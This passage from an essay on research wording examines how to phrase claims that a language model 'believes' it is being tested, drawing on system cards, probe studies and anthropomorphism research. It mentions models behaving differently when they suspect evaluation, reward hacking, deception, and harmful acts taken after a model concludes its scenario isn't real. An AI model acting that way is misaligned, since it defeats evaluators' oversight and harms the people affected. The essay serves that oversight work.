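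In its MASK results, the card refers to the model's "elicited belief", and that one adjective makes clear where the evidence came from.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an attempt in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 to separate a state that is merely present from one that affects behaviour. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak, or the state was "not connected to anything the model does". A score of 6 or more meant the readouts linked the state to a particular choice. Of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, 43% scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

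The distinction is useful, but the judge inferred the link from readouts and did not test it by changing the state. In the invented example with $t$ and $f$, a judge who saw signs of a test alongside honest behaviour could infer a link that wasn't there. Similarly, the post's main complaint is that the card contains almost nothing about how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

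### Published advice

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often researchers describe their systems in human terms. For each mention of a system in a paper's abstract, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it":

$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{he})+P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if any sentence scored above zero. Among papers about language models, the share of such abstracts rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. In a separate collection of papers on language processing from 2007 to 2022, interpretability was one of the areas with the highest rates. These figures show how common the wording is, but not how often it is wrong, because a well-supported sentence attributing a belief to a model could score as high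 as a careless one.

Ibrahim and Cheng recommend a "both-and" approach, in which researchers keep human comparisons but also look for alternatives, such as Shanahan's description of models as playing roles. They warn researchers not to infer an intention to deceive from deceptive output, or a general trait from behaviour in one context. The same advice applies to evaluation awareness, where a claim about "these runs" is often more accurate than one about "the model".

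Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper is titled *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Its evidence came from decoding, so Williams and colleagues ask whether the title should be taken literally. They favour saying how belief-like a state is, rather than saying that it knows something. Their distinction between vehicle and content also suggests replacing "the test feature" with "this direction at layer 30" when the speaker means the vehicle, or "the property of being a test" when the speaker means the content.

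They also describe a problem with defining mental words too weakly. If "deception" meant only output that predictably misleads users, a model could deceive without being in any particular internal state. But researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's activations need a definition that depends on its internal states.

Anthropic's September card also specifies, in its section on model welfare, who or what has the states in question. The section focuses on the Claude assistant character, treats individual instances as the possible holders of interests, and assumes that traits such as preferences carry over between instances. A report on evaluation awareness could state its assumptions as clearly, since a suspicion in one conversation might not recur in the next.

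### The case for keeping short sentences

Some objections to strict rewording are practical. Belief sentences are short, and most readers can follow them without knowing what a linear probe is. They also suggest predictions that a description of the evidence doesn't. "The readouts mentioned testing at 14 of 50 tokens" gives little idea of what the model will do next. But a model that believes it is being tested might treat the people in the scenario as invented, expect someone to check its work, or assume that deleting a file would do no harm.

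This last possibility matters for safety because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic's September card includes a measure of how often models act in seriously harmful ways after concluding that their situation isn't real. Someone who had recorded only that signs of a test correlate with good behaviour might not have thought to measure this.

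Cautious wording can also obscure a testable hypothesis. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, a forum post, defines unreasonable beliefs as ones that are false and "not appropriately responsive to reasoning and evidence". Researchers can test whether a model has such a belief by giving it good evidence and checking whether its answers and actions change. The more cautious-sounding description "the model often outputs this false statement" doesn't suggest that test.

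Researchers can keep the short sentence if they first state what they mean by it. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) starts with questions in ordinary language, such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. He proposes training an AI assistant to turn each question into a "testable empirical criterion" and then produce data that meets it.

The longer statement still has to support the short one. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is about models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored. According to its subtitle, researchers found an internal signal that "accompanies" this behaviour and built probes to detect it. A signal could accompany cheating without being knowledge of it, so the subtitle clarifies the title but doesn't fully justify it. Short sentences also spread without their explanations. Many people will have read the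 sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Fortune without opening the system card.

For the coding task, the investigator could write that "believed it was being tested" means that her probe scored the run higher than 99% of real conversations, and that suppressing the probe's direction made the model cheat more often in similar runs. She could then use the phrase in the rest of her report. If another researcher found that suppressing the direction had no effect when the prompts were in Russian, they would both know that the second part of the claim did not hold for those prompts.
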